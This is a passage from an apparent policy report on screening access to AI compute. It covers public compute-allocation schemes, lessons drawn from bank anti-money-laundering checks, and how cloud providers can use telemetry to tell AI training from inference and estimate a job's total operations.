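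Subsidy law provides another check, more or less by accident. A small company doing industrial research can receive at most 70% of a project's cost as free compute and must fund the rest. A shell company with no employees would struggle to write a convincing budget for such a project. UKRI's largest award to a single project, 1.4 million chip-hours, would cost about $3.8 million at the October 2026 price. A small company receiving that award would have to find about $1.6 million for staff and other costs, although UKRI may value its chips differently.

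In the United States, start-ups and small businesses need a federal grant before they can apply to NAIRR, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. The agency that awarded the grant will normally have looked at the company already. NAIRR also publishes each project leader's name and institution, a summary of the project and the resources awarded. Few commercial customers would accept this disclosure, but it lets outside experts spot a worrying project without new inspection powers.

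### What the reviewers score

One staff member gives each Gateway application a light review. The criteria are whether the project fits the programme, uses AI in a new way, will produce useful results and supports government policy; none concerns misuse. If there are too many good applications, UKRI chooses partly by lottery and favours first-time users.

According to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access*, EuroHPC's quickest route, for beginners, is first-come, first-served and takes at most two working days, during which staff check the applicant's eligibility and the technical side of the proposal. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* describes the next route up, which offers up to 50,000 chip-hours, with approval within four working days. That allocation is about four times what the London researchers used to train their eye-disease model. Four days is probably too short for staff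 to consult a biologist, though it is long enough to confirm that a company exists.

American reviewers spend more time on each application. At least two read each proposal, which can be up to three pages long, and score its fit with the programme's priorities, the team's readiness and experience, the feasibility of the method, the need for the chips and the estimate of how many are needed. Michael and Middelkoop compare checking the estimate to marking a maths problem. They criticise a sample request for 18,000 hours on four-chip machines because its figures do not add up to the total. They praise another that multiplies 200 planned training runs by the time a similar run had taken.

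A calculation like that is useful for safety, although nobody requested it for that purpose. It forecasts the project's jobs, so staff at the computing centre could compare the forecast with what the team later runs. Commercial providers seldom get so much detail from a customer.

The large British call, UKRI's *AI open access call*, comes closest to including a question about danger. One of its four criteria is how applicants will manage "ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations". A careful applicant might discuss whether a model could help somebody design a toxin, but a discussion of patient privacy or biased data would answer the question just as well.

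The marking is also unusual because applicants review up to five of one another's proposals, and UKRI rejects anyone who fails to do so. It arranges the groups so that reviewers cannot improve their own chances by marking others down. This gives UKRI plenty of scientific expertise at little cost, but a fusion physicist may not recognise a dangerous biology project, and engineering biology is one of the call's priorities.

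British start-ups can apply separately to Sovereign AI, the government unit that backs AI companies. The unit judges applicants on their strategic value to the country, growth plans, technical quality and need for chips, according to Sovereign AI's *Procurement*. It carries out due diligence and expects companies to obey the law, but names only copyright law. Its priorities include "dual-use systems", which have both civilian and military uses, so a feature that might worry a safety reviewer could help an application.

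Some schemes favour safety research. The first call from the American NAIRR Pilot, in 2024, emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", and EuroHPC's route for scientists has a stated focus on ethical AI. These preferences concern the subject of the research, so a team could study how to make models more trustworthy and still train a dangerous one, for example to test a defence against it.

### Whether one award could train a frontier model

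The next table converts each award into operations and compares it with 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act adds duties for developers. The conversion uses 1.4 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour, which is what an H100 delivers at 40% utilisation.

| Award | Chip-hours | Operations | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Gateway | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 0.1% |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane, maximum | 50,000 | 7 × 10^22 | 0.7% |
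| UK start-up award, maximum | 1 million | 1.4 × 10^24 | 14% |
| UK open access call, maximum | 1.4 million | 2 × 10^24 | 20% |
| EuroHPC Large Scale, maximum | 2.4 million | 3.4 × 10^24 | 34% |
| India's award to Sarvam AI | 18 million | 2.5 × 10^25 | 250% |

The EuroHPC maximum comes from IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPC JU supercomputers* (2025). Its operations figure is an upper estimate because some EuroHPC machines have older chips. On Nvidia's A100, which is about a third as fast as an H100, the same award would provide 1.1 × 10^24 operations. The British figures need little adjustment because Isambard-AI's chips are closely related to the H100.

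NAIRR has no single maximum, but its awards appear to be small. The request that Michael and Middelkoop praise was for 50,000 chip-hours, plus time on another type of processor. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on one machine, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. (NSF is the National Science Foundation, which leads the scheme.)

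*The NAIRR Pilot*, a 2024 paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, put the scheme's first allocations at about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, enough to train GPT-3.5 once but not GPT-4. That total leaves out nearly a quarter of the hours, because they were not tied to a particular machine, and is based on the chips being fully busy. At 40% utilisation it would be 1.3 × 10^24, less than a single project could now receive in Britain. NAIRR has grown since then, but no university team could have trained a frontier model on its share.

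India is the exception. In April 2025 its government chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a large language model for the country and promised it 4,096 H100s for six months. If Sarvam kept them running throughout, it would have about 18 million chip-hours, two and a half times what a training run of 10^25 operations needs. Developers also use chip time for trials and failed runs, so the award does not show that Sarvam did a training run that large.

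The Indian award also shows that a large order is of limited use as a warning sign. The government knew who Sarvam was and that it planned to train a large model, which was the reason for the award. Screening for identity and purpose would have found no problem. To check safety, the government would have had to ask how Sarvam was going to test the model and what it would do if the tests went badly.

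Officials have capped British and European awards below 10^25 operations, though the machines are large enough to reach it. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, according to UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, and together they could perform 10^25 operations in 54 days. A project that spread the maximum award evenly over six months would use about 320 chips at a time.

The cap applies to each project rather than each organisation. One person may lead only one application to the large call, but a university or company can submit any number, and five maximum awards would add up to 10^25 operations. The call offered 8 million chip-hours in total, so one organisation would have had to win nearly all of them to reach that total, and UKRI would surely have noticed.

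The caps are rising because of demand. By June 2026 start-ups had sent Sovereign AI more than 200 applications, some of them to build frontier models, for a total of over 67 million chip-hours (Sovereign AI, *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups*, 2026). Isambard-AI can supply only about 48 million a year. Sovereign AI responded by doubling the compute available to start-ups, and the government plans to expand the whole scheme at least twentyfold between 2025 and 2030.

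The EU is planning on a bigger scale, with up to seven "AI Gigafactories" that can handle large-scale frontier training, according to Scientific Computing World's *EuroHPC launches AI Gigafactories call to expand Europe's sovereign AI computing capacity*. Under provisional plans, each site would start with the equivalent of at least 25,000 H100s. A customer using all of that capacity could complete 10^25 operations in 12 days. The sites will depend heavily on private investors, who will want paying customers, so the sites may screen more like a commercial cloud than a research council.

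### When the funder does not own the machine

In the British scheme, the people who approve projects work closely with the people who run the computer. Bristol has a description of each research project, records of its users' activity and a contract that limits them to the approved work. It can compare the plan with the usage without another organisation's help.

With vouchers and credits, the funder holds some of this information and the cloud provider holds the rest. Canada's AI Compute Access Fund pays up to two-thirds of a small or medium-sized company's bill for Canadian cloud computing, up to C$5 million per award. At that limit, the full bill would be C$7.5 million. This would buy about 2 million H100 hours at the October 2026 price, enough for 2.8 × 10^24 operations.

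Several Chinese cities issue compute vouchers. Shenzhen covers up to half the cost of renting chips to train large models, or 60% for start-ups, and pays a company no more than 10 million yuan. At the 50% rate, the maximum voucher could support a contract worth 20 million yuan, or roughly a million H100 hours. A city that reimburses a contract can ask for the invoices to confirm that the company rented the chips, but it would learn little from them about the model the company trained.

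India's national portal is a mix of a voucher scheme and a public computer. Start-ups, students, researchers and public bodies apply through the government, which pays up to 40% of the price for ordinary users. Approved private companies supply the chips.

The American scheme uses both methods. Most of its chips are in federally funded centres, but NSF announced that Voltage Park, a private cloud company, had agreed to contribute a million H100 hours. Microsoft offered up to $3.5 million in cloud credits for research on drugs, materials and chip design, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* (2025).

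NAIRR keeps its providers well informed. A committee with a representative from every provider matches successful proposals to machines, so a private company can learn what a project is for before it supplies the chips. Applicants who want only government machines can ask to stay hidden from the private partners. Canada or Shenzhen could get a similar result by requiring in each voucher that the provider receive the project summary and the funder receive a monthly count of chip-hours. Neither condition would require anyone to look at the customer's code.

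Subsidies also create an incentive to resell that full-price rental does not, because anyone who gets an H100 hour free, or at 40% off, can make money by letting somebody else use it. A funder that checks only the applicant could end up paying for a stranger's training run, and with a voucher only the provider would be able to notice.

### Monitoring, penalties and known misuse

Users of Isambard-AI accept a contract that gives the operator, the University of Bristol, strong powers. The university's *Access Terms* forbid users to share accounts, use the machine outside the approved project, or exchange data with places the university or UKRI has not approved. The university can ask for information about users' data and software, pass project details to the government, and stop any program if necessary to protect its interests or other users' work. It can also close an account that poses a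 security risk to the machine "or any third party".

That last phrase might cover a model that can attack other people's computers, but it's less clear whether it would cover one that explained how to grow a pathogen. The section on AI and national security deals mainly with export controls, secrecy and foreign access, and tells users to follow government guidance on AI. It does not mention dangerous capabilities.

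The terms also ban commercial use and seem to have been written for universities. Start-ups with awards from Sovereign AI may well sign a different agreement, since the awards are meant to build successful companies.

Under UKRI's agreement with Bristol, excerpted in University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, the two organisations must identify the new ethical and legal problems that running AI supercomputers raises and take them to the relevant regulator or approval body. The agreement covers building and running the machine but expressly excludes users' research on it. Users and their employers are responsible for that research, and UKRI expects the organisations it funds to investigate their own partners.

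Bristol deals with minor breaches itself and may tell the project leader or the funder. In serious cases, users can expect to be suspended during an investigation and may lose access permanently. Bristol reports crimes to the police where appropriate. A researcher whose career depends on public grants has more to lose than a start-up that can rent chips elsewhere.

NAIRR and EuroHPC rely more on reports from project teams. These reports help a funder see whether the science succeeded, but a team that had done something forbidden would be unlikely to disclose it.

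There appears to be no known case of anyone training a dangerous AI model on a public allocation. The known abuses involve cryptocurrency. In 2014 the NSF's inspector general reported that a researcher had used more than $150,000 worth of supercomputer time at two universities to mine bitcoin worth $8,000 to $10,000. Both universities ended the researcher's access, and the government suspended the researcher from federal funding.

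In May 2020, hackers used stolen logins to break into supercomputers across Europe. Operators took several machines offline, including ARCHER, then Britain's national academic supercomputer. Investigators found cryptocurrency-mining software on some of the affected systems.

Better checks on applicants would not have stopped either incident, because the bitcoin miner was a genuine researcher and the hackers were using genuine researchers' accounts. Comparing each project's activity with its plan would have been more likely to work in both cases. The incidents are weak evidence that this would work for AI, though, because mining is unrelated to most research projects, whereas someone training a forbidden model on an AI supercomputer would be doing roughly what everyone else there does.

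### How much tiered access the schemes have adopted

Heim and Anderljung wanted projects with more compute to meet stricter safety conditions. Public schemes do scrutinise larger requests more closely, but they have left out most of those conditions. An applicant for 5,000 European chip-hours waits two days, while one who wants a million goes through peer review. The extra scrutiny is mainly meant to avoid wasting scarce chips on poor projects.

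American planners came fairly close to proposing full AI safety screening. The NAIRR Task Force (2023) recommended that "as the size of the request grows larger, the bar for review increases". It also recommended an ethics board, annual training for every user and a separate secure zone with tighter controls. But the secure zone was for sensitive data, such as medical records, so a project that used only public data could have stayed in the open zone however powerful its model. The ethical review was to concentrate on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

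In Britain, UKRI could ask every applicant whether the model might help someone make a weapon or break into computers, and whether the team plans to release its parameters. Applicants could lie, but Bristol's terms already make them guarantee that their answers in any due diligence assessment are accurate. If an answer were false, Bristol would have grounds to end the project without proving that the model was dangerous.

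A specialist would have to read the answers. The open access call had 8 million chip-hours to allocate, so it could support at most 16 projects of 500,000 or more. One specialist could read 16 proposals in a few days, which should ease the worry about delaying academics. The government already employs suitable people at the AI Security Institute, and Bristol's agreement with UKRI lists the institute's predecessor among the machine's intended users.

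Size alone would be a poor way to choose which proposals the specialist sees, because a 10,000-hour Gateway project on a small biological model would fall below the limit. The staff member who reviews Gateway applications could send the specialist any in which the applicant answered yes to the question or proposed work on pathogens or toxins.

Public schemes generally expect researchers to publish. Bristol's terms require users to share useful results, NAIRR requires project results to be open, and the NAIRR Task Force wanted exceptions to its open-source rule only for certain small businesses and protected data. This is nearly always a sensible return for public money. But if a team found that its model could help design a pathogen, releasing the parameters would be very dangerous, so a scheme that asks applicants about danger also needs a rule that lets them keep such a model private.

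The United States has a good opportunity to add both. In September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) announced a five-year, $35 million award to set up a permanent operations centre for NAIRR. NSF says the centre will run the national portal, so a question added there could reach applicants for public and private machines.

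## What bank customer checks have achieved against money laundering

American banks have had to report large cash transactions since 1972, and Egan and Heim modelled their scheme for compute providers on the rules that grew out of that duty. Hardly anyone has tried to screen compute customers for dangerous training, so banking has the longest record to learn from. Its experience only partly supports such screening, because bank records help investigators build cases but nobody has shown that the checks reduce crime.

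### How a bank checks a customer

Money laundering means making the proceeds of crime look like honest income. If a drug trafficker forms a company and asks an American bank to open an account for it, the bank has to identify the company, find out who owns or controls it, and judge how likely it is to be moving criminal money. The bank should examine riskier customers more closely.

The bank monitors the account once it is open. If the trafficker deposits more than $10,000 in cash in one day, the bank files a currency transaction report, even if the deposit looks normal. If something looks odd, such as a small café repeatedly receiving transfers from abroad, the bank files a suspicious activity report and must not tell the customer.

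Both reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. FinCEN is the American financial intelligence unit, an office that collects reports from banks and lets investigators search them. Egan and Heim count 166 of these units in the Egmont Group, through which they share information across borders. Most banks must also train their staff, appoint a compliance officer and arrange independent audits, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.)

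The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes the international standards against money laundering and assesses how well each country follows them. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, credit it with persuading nearly every country to pass anti-money-laundering laws. In the 1990s, sceptics expected competition for mobile capital to lower standards everywhere. Opponents of compute screening make a similar prediction about customers who move abroad, so the spread of the bank rules is encouraging, although it took about 25 years.

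### The history of the $10,000 report

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, and the Treasury set the $10,000 limit for reporting cash transactions two years later. Regulators did little to enforce the Act, and banks largely ignored it until 1985, when the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Egan and Heim write that reports then rose sharply, but so did evasion, as customers split up their cash to stay under the limit.

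Congress banned structuring, which means splitting cash transactions to stay under the reporting limit, in the Money Laundering Control Act of 1986 (Judge and Kashyap, 2024, *Anti-Money Laundering*), not in the PATRIOT Act of 2001. In 1987 the Treasury also told banks to add together cash transactions that they knew were by or for the same person on the same day. The government responded within about two years of the Bank of Boston penalty, but 14 years after it had set the limit. A compute law could include both rules from the start.

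The $10,000 reporting limit has never changed. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023. GAO calculates that adjusting the limit for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Banks, casinos and other businesses filed about 167 million cash reports between 2014 and 2023, and investigators opened about 9 million of them (5.4%) through FinCEN's portal.

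That percentage leaves out agencies that download the reports and search them on their own computers. GAO counted both routes for one year, 2023, and found that agencies had opened less than 3% of the reports from the previous decade. The other reports cost money to prepare and were of little use. As chip time gets cheaper, a compute threshold could become outdated in the same way.

### How much criminal money the rules stop

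The best-known estimates suggest that authorities capture about 1% of criminal money at most. Judge and Kashyap cite estimates of 0.2% from the United Nations in 2011 and 1.1% from Europol in 2016. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimated less than 0.1%. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes Pol's estimate that authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. On these figures, businesses spend about $100 for each dollar that authorities intercept.

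Pol admits that the data are poor and the findings are not definitive. The $3 billion figure is more reliable because governments know roughly how much they have seized, but the $3 trillion figure is largely guesswork.

Judge and Kashyap's more basic objection is that the share seized is a poor measure of deterrence. Suppose the rules had deterred half of all profitable crime, cutting criminals' income from $6 trillion to $3 trillion, and the police still seized $3 billion. The rules would have been very successful, but the capture rate would be only 0.1%.

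To measure deterrence, researchers would have to compare crime in places with and without the rules, or find out whether launderers now charge more. No study appears to have isolated the effect in this way. Levi and Reuter's *Money Laundering* (2006) found only anecdotes about how the rules affected laundering prices and criminals' choices. Its data "weakly suggest" that the rules had not suppressed much crime. Nazzari and Reuter's *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (2025) still found no evidence that laundering was declining or becoming harder or more expensive.

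Judge and Kashyap are more positive and have no doubt that the rules deter some crime. But they infer this mainly from how much investigators use the reports, and reports can help the police without deterring criminals.

The official assessments don't settle the matter either. FATF called the American system "well developed and robust" in 2016, but criticised the lack of timely information on who owned companies and the light duties on lawyers, accountants and estate agents. No country has done outstandingly well in every category. Judge and Kashyap also point out that countries' representatives at FATF often work within the system they are assessing.

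Findley and colleagues quote FATF's executive secretary, David Lewis, as saying in 2019 that the preventive measures expected of banks had "a 100% failure rate". FATF's president complained two years later that most banks and supervisors made sure the forms were correct but paid too little attention to the real risks.

### Help for investigators

There is better evidence on how investigators use bank reports after a crime. GAO surveyed a sample of more than 5,000 staff at the six federal agencies that use FinCEN's database most. According to Judge and Kashyap, most respondents at every agency had used bank reports to start or assist new investigations, and 72% overall had used them in existing ones.

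The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, reported that almost 89% of its criminal investigations in the 2025 financial year had a main suspect who appeared in a bank report, but only 11.7% began with such a report (CPA Practice Advisor, *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations*). The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank critical of the rules, takes the 11.7% to cover only suspicious activity reports and says cash reports started another 9.2%. On either reading, most investigations did not begin with a bank report.

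The 89% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because people who commit financial crimes tend to handle a lot of money, and anyone who does that is likely to appear somewhere among many millions of reports. The figure also does not measure how many cases would have failed without the report. Law enforcement agencies usually do not record which reports were useful, so FinCEN cannot tell banks which kinds of report to send more of, as MeriTalk noted in its coverage of another GAO audit.

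Compute providers could give investigators similar help just by keeping records, but that help would be less useful if it came late. Investigators can still use last year's bank statement to help convict a trafficker and find the money. They can also use a record of last year's training run to identify the developer, but they cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

The bank rules have also been easy to adapt to new purposes. American politicians expanded them in the 1980s to fight the drug trade and after September 2001 to find terrorists' money. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, governments used them to enforce sanctions. FinCEN searched an initial 7,000 reports and found 454 that described transactions linked to Russian oligarchs, senior officials and people under sanctions.

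A government that built compute checks for export control could likewise use them later for safety, if they covered domestic customers and recorded how much compute each customer used. Civil-liberties groups would worry that the checks could be put to new uses.

### Researchers posing as customers

Two large experiments tested whether businesses follow the rules when they don't know anyone is watching. In the first, researchers posing as consultants emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for clients. They asked what identity documents were needed to set up a shell company, which is a company with no real business of its own. International standards require such firms to be able to trace a company to its real owner.

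Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2013) published early results in *Using Field Experiments in International Relations* and repeated the exercise a decade later. The table gives the outcomes that Findley and colleagues report for both rounds.

| Response to the email | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the business | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for certified identity documents | 9.7% | 5.6% |
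| Asked for identity documents without certification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Offered a company with no identity documents | 8.7% | 10% |

Of the firms that replied, 22% would have sold an untraceable company in the first round and about a quarter in the second. A criminal would have needed to email about 11 firms to find a willing one in 2010–11 and about 10 a decade later. The two groups of firms were not identical, so the slight worsening may not reflect a real change, but there was no visible improvement after ten years of new rules.

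Firms in offshore centres such as the Cayman Islands were less willing than those in rich countries to set up untraceable companies. In the first round, a customer had to try more than 25 offshore firms to get one, compared with about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. American firms seldom replied, but more than 40% of those that did asked for no identification. Offshore centres had come under heavy international pressure to tighten their laws, and the difference suggests that pressure can change what businesses do. Across jurisdictions, though, the strictness of the written rules accounted for only about 17% of the variation in firms' behaviour.

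These firms were not banks, and many countries do not regulate them. The results are most useful for judging how easily someone could obtain a front company through which to rent chips.

In the second experiment, the researchers legally formed a dozen shell companies and wrote to the banks themselves, around the world, to ask about opening accounts, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). Some companies came from tax havens such as the British Virgin Islands, and others from countries with a reputation for corruption. Companies from Australia and New Zealand served as the low-risk comparison. Findley, Nielson and Sharman's conference draft *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021) reports that 22.7% of the 15,563 approaches, made to about 5,000 banks, received a reply.

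*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports that the banks it studied made little or no distinction between risky and harmless companies, and were indifferent to how much money a company might bring in. In the paper's draft, banks did turn away customers more often if they demanded secrecy or had links to Pakistan, which the researchers used to signal a risk of terrorist financing. But they did not ask the risky customers they accepted for more proof of identity.

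Findley and colleagues suspect that large organisations follow set routines and struggle to make the individual judgements the rules require. An email exchange tests only the first step, and a bank might have checked more carefully before opening an account. The many banks that did not reply may also have been quietly screening out bad customers, although about 75% had ignored a harmless enquiry beforehand.

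Self-service cloud accounts seem likely to have the same weakness, because they are designed so that nobody has to think about each customer. A compute provider negotiating a $190 million contract is in a better position, because senior staff will spend weeks on the deal anyway.

Sellers of computing power will want to make the sale, just as banks profit from the customers they must police. *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2025), which summarises Nazzari and Reuter's review, reports that authorities have fined virtually every large bank in the United States and western Europe for laundering violations. Many of the cases involved the board of directors. The fines did not hurt share prices and may have raised them.

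Egan and Heim found it reassuring that the companies with the most computing power also have the most resources for compliance, but the same was true of the biggest banks. A compute law would probably need a penalty that companies fear more than a fine, such as losing access to new chips.

### The American register of company owners

Egan and Heim wrote their proposal shortly before the US government started a national register of beneficial owners, which they presented as FinCEN's answer to shell companies. The register opened in January 2024 and has since lost nearly all its purpose.

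GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026) describes the decline of the federal register of company owners. Courts paused the reporting deadlines in December 2024 and January 2025 after companies and others sued. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all American companies, which cut the number that had to report their owners from about 32.5 million to about 124,000. Federal agencies were by then rarely searching the register, and three of the six that had joined a trial of it dropped out.

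On 11 August 2026 FinCEN made permanent the exemption of American companies from reporting their owners, and said it would delete the information Americans had already filed. The rule took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. Only some foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and they need not name American owners. Randall (2026), in *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn*, describes widening gaps in the information financial advisers use to check their clients.

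Compute providers could not have used the register even at its height, because the law opened it only to government agencies and, with a company's consent, to financial institutions. Congress would have had to extend access to cloud companies. Officials could have used the register to check what a provider told them, but now they mostly cannot. When a company is formed, most American states do not ask who owns it, so a provider has to take the customer's word or pay someone to investigate.

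A foreign buyer of computing power can form a company in Delaware without telling FinCEN who owns it, which matters for export control. An American who wants to train a model unobserved can do the same. In February 2026 FinCEN also stopped requiring banks to identify and verify a company's owners each time the company opens a new account. A compute provider therefore has less reason to assume that a customer's bank has recently checked who owns the company.

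A public register can contain false entries if nobody checks them. Findley and colleagues found one on the British register for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. The identity checks that Companies House has since introduced should keep out invented people, but not a real person who poses as the owner for someone else. To rule that out, a provider has to trace where the money comes from, a question Megaspeed's accounts should have raised.

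### Costs and abandoned customers

Financial companies worldwide spent about $274 billion fighting financial crime in 2022, according to an industry survey that Judge and Kashyap cite. That was $60 billion more than two years earlier. Banks have to check all their customers, so the figure is a poor guide to the cost of checking a few large compute customers.

Banks can also save money by dropping customers who are expensive to check. The Global Anticorruption Blog reports that banks commonly cut ties with whole countries to reduce their risk, and that South Sudan struggles to get international finance because it cannot meet FATF's standards. In the bank experiment, the banks that noticed a risky customer likewise tended to refuse it outright.

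Compute providers, like banks, would be tempted to refuse customers who are hard to check. If a mistake could lead to a heavy penalty, a provider might turn away a university in a poor country instead of paying someone to confirm that it exists. A high threshold for checks would exempt most such customers.

The bank rules also offer some support for the privacy objection. In 2020 reporters obtained more than 2,500 confidential FinCEN documents, most of them suspicious activity reports. These reports record only suspicions, so the people they name may have done nothing wrong. A leaked report on a compute customer could likewise damage a company's reputation.

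### False alarms

Judge and Kashyap count just over 60,000 suspicious activity reports from all financial businesses in 1996 and 3.6 million in 2022, or about 10,000 a day. Better software and more fraud may explain some of the increase. Banks may also report anything doubtful because regulators can punish them for failing to file a report.

Even a good check produces many false alarms when nearly all customers are harmless. Suppose a provider's check wrongly flags 1% of harmless customers and catches every dangerous one. The table compares the results of checking a million customers and checking 2,000 large ones, with one dangerous customer in each group. It uses $4,500 as the cost of investigating an alert, the top of the range that the Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited for bank reviews.

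| | Every customer | Large customers only |
|---|---|---|
| Customers checked | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| False alerts | 10,000 | 20 |
| Chance that any one alert is genuine | 1 in 10,001 | 1 in 21 |
| Cost of investigating the false alerts | $45 million | $90,000 |

An investigator can examine each of 21 alerts properly, but faced with 10,001 will probably start closing them after a glance and may close the one that matters.

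The result holds up well even if the check is less accurate. Large AI projects are all unusual in some way, so a check might wrongly flag 20% of the 2,000 customers. That would still mean only 400 false alerts and a bill of $1.8 million. The figure of 2,000 customers is also high, since Heim and Egan counted fewer than a dozen organisations training at 10^26 operations in 2023.

This is the strongest reason to expect compute screening to do better than bank screening, but it holds only if the dangerous customers are among the large ones. If a small customer can do as much harm, the provider would still have to check a million people.

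### Where compute differs from money

Money is interchangeable, and a launderer can send it through several countries in a day. A large training run, by contrast, stays in one place for weeks or months, so the computing provider has time to question the customer and can stop the run if the answers are unsatisfactory.

Criminals can also avoid banks. As American banks became stricter, launderers had more reason to use money services businesses, such as firms that transfer cash abroad. In 1994, Congress required all of these businesses to register, but Judge and Kashyap describe the supervision of them as weak. Compute marketplaces could offer a similar way around stricter providers, though mainly for smaller jobs.

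In other ways, banks have the easier task. They can study customers convicted of laundering, and they know roughly what those customers' accounts looked like. Compute providers have few, if any, confirmed cases of dangerous training to study, so they cannot tell how many such cases a check would miss.

Banks also look for the proceeds of something that is already a crime. Training a model that might be dangerous is generally legal, so a provider told to report "suspicious" training would have to guess what the government meant. A law could define the term by the size of the job or the purpose of the model. The provider can measure the size, but it has to know something about what the customer is running to learn the purpose.

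## Whether a provider can tell what a customer is running

A compute provider can usually tell whether a large customer is training a model or serving one to users, and roughly how many operations the work has taken, without opening the customer's files. This information would be enough to enforce a compute threshold, but the provider cannot tell what the model is learning. The evidence comes mostly from simulations and small experiments.

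### What the provider can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and read the privacy policies of several more. The table summarises their findings.

| What a provider might observe | What it suggests | Did providers collect it in 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips, and how they are linked | Whether a large training run is possible | Yes, to set up the machines |
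| Hours of use | The most operations the customer could have performed | Yes, for billing |
| Power draw | How hard the chips are working, and in what rhythm | Some did |
| Traffic between servers | Which chips are working on the same job | Some did |
| Processor and memory use | Whether the work is steady or irregular | Some did |
| Operations counted by number format | The size of the job, and whether it is AI at all | Possible, but unusual for a single customer |
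| Changes to a model's parameters in memory | Whether the model is learning | Not yet possible |
| Code, training data and settings | What the model is for | No, by design |

The first two rows are almost impossible for a customer to fake, because the provider assigned the chips and sent the bill. A customer can alter the next four by changing how its software runs, though this usually slows the software down.

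The last row reflects cloud companies' promise not to look at customers' data except to keep the machines working or obey the law. Providers also see less when they rent out "bare metal", a whole machine on which the customer installs all the software. They still control the network and the electricity supply, but readings from inside the chips are harder to get.

Most of this information already has a commercial use, such as billing or finding faulty hardware, so a safety scheme could begin without a new monitoring system. But one party would need to hold all the information, and on a compute marketplace the platform has the account records while the machine's owner has the power readings.

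### How training differs from inference

A training step consists of a forward pass (running a batch of examples through the model), a backward pass (calculating how to change the parameters) and an optimiser update (changing them). Inference needs only the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Training on a batch therefore uses more energy than running the model on it.

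Suppose a customer rents 4,000 linked H100s and says it is running a chatbot. The provider can't tell much from the number of chips, since a popular chatbot might need that many, but it can also look at the network traffic. In a training run, the chips exchange large amounts of data in a pattern that repeats at every step, and very little passes between them and the internet. A chatbot's chips work in smaller groups, and questions and answers flow in and out of the data centre all day.

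Processor use is another clue, because it stays fairly constant during training but rises and falls with the number of people using a chatbot. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of how data centres affect power networks, describes training runs that keep thousands of chips at or near full rated power for several days to several months. The power can also drop within seconds to 20–25% of that level and recover just as fast.

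Training also makes the whole building's power draw rise and fall about once a second, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). Chips use more electricity while they calculate and less while they exchange results, and in a training run they switch between the two at the same time. Inference doesn't produce this regular pattern, because requests arrive irregularly and the mix of work changes at every step.

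If the supposed chatbot showed steady processor use, repeating traffic and a regular pulse, the provider would have good reason to question the customer. Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider prepare by listing the hardware set-ups large enough for the most advanced training and recording how known jobs behave on each. The provider would then ask customers on those set-ups to declare what they are running, compare the declarations with the readings automatically, and have staff follow up doubtful cases.

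### Counting the operations

Heim and colleagues call the second task compute accounting. In its simplest form, the provider multiplies four numbers:

operations = chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation.

Llama 3 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, makes a useful test because Meta published the total. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, give the hardware as 16,384 H100s for 54 days, which comes to

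16,384 × 54 × 24 ≈ 21.2 million chip-hours.

If every chip had run at its peak of about 10^15 operations a second throughout, the total would have been

21.2 million × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 7.6 × 10^25 operations.

No real run gets near that ceiling. At 40% utilisation the estimate is 3.1 × 10^25, and at 30% to 50% it is between 2.3 and 3.8 × 10^25. Meta's reported figure of 3.8 × 10^25 is at the top of that range, partly because the full run lasted longer than 54 days.

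An estimate this rough is still good enough to apply a threshold of 10^25 operations. To stay below it, Meta would have had to keep utilisation under 13%, which is implausibly low for anyone renting 16,384 H100s. To rule out a run above 10^26 operations, a provider would also need to know which number format the customer used. An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so allowing for 8-bit work raises the ceiling from below 10^26 to about 1.5 × 10^26. Counting operations by number format would resolve this, but providers seldom take that reading for a single customer.

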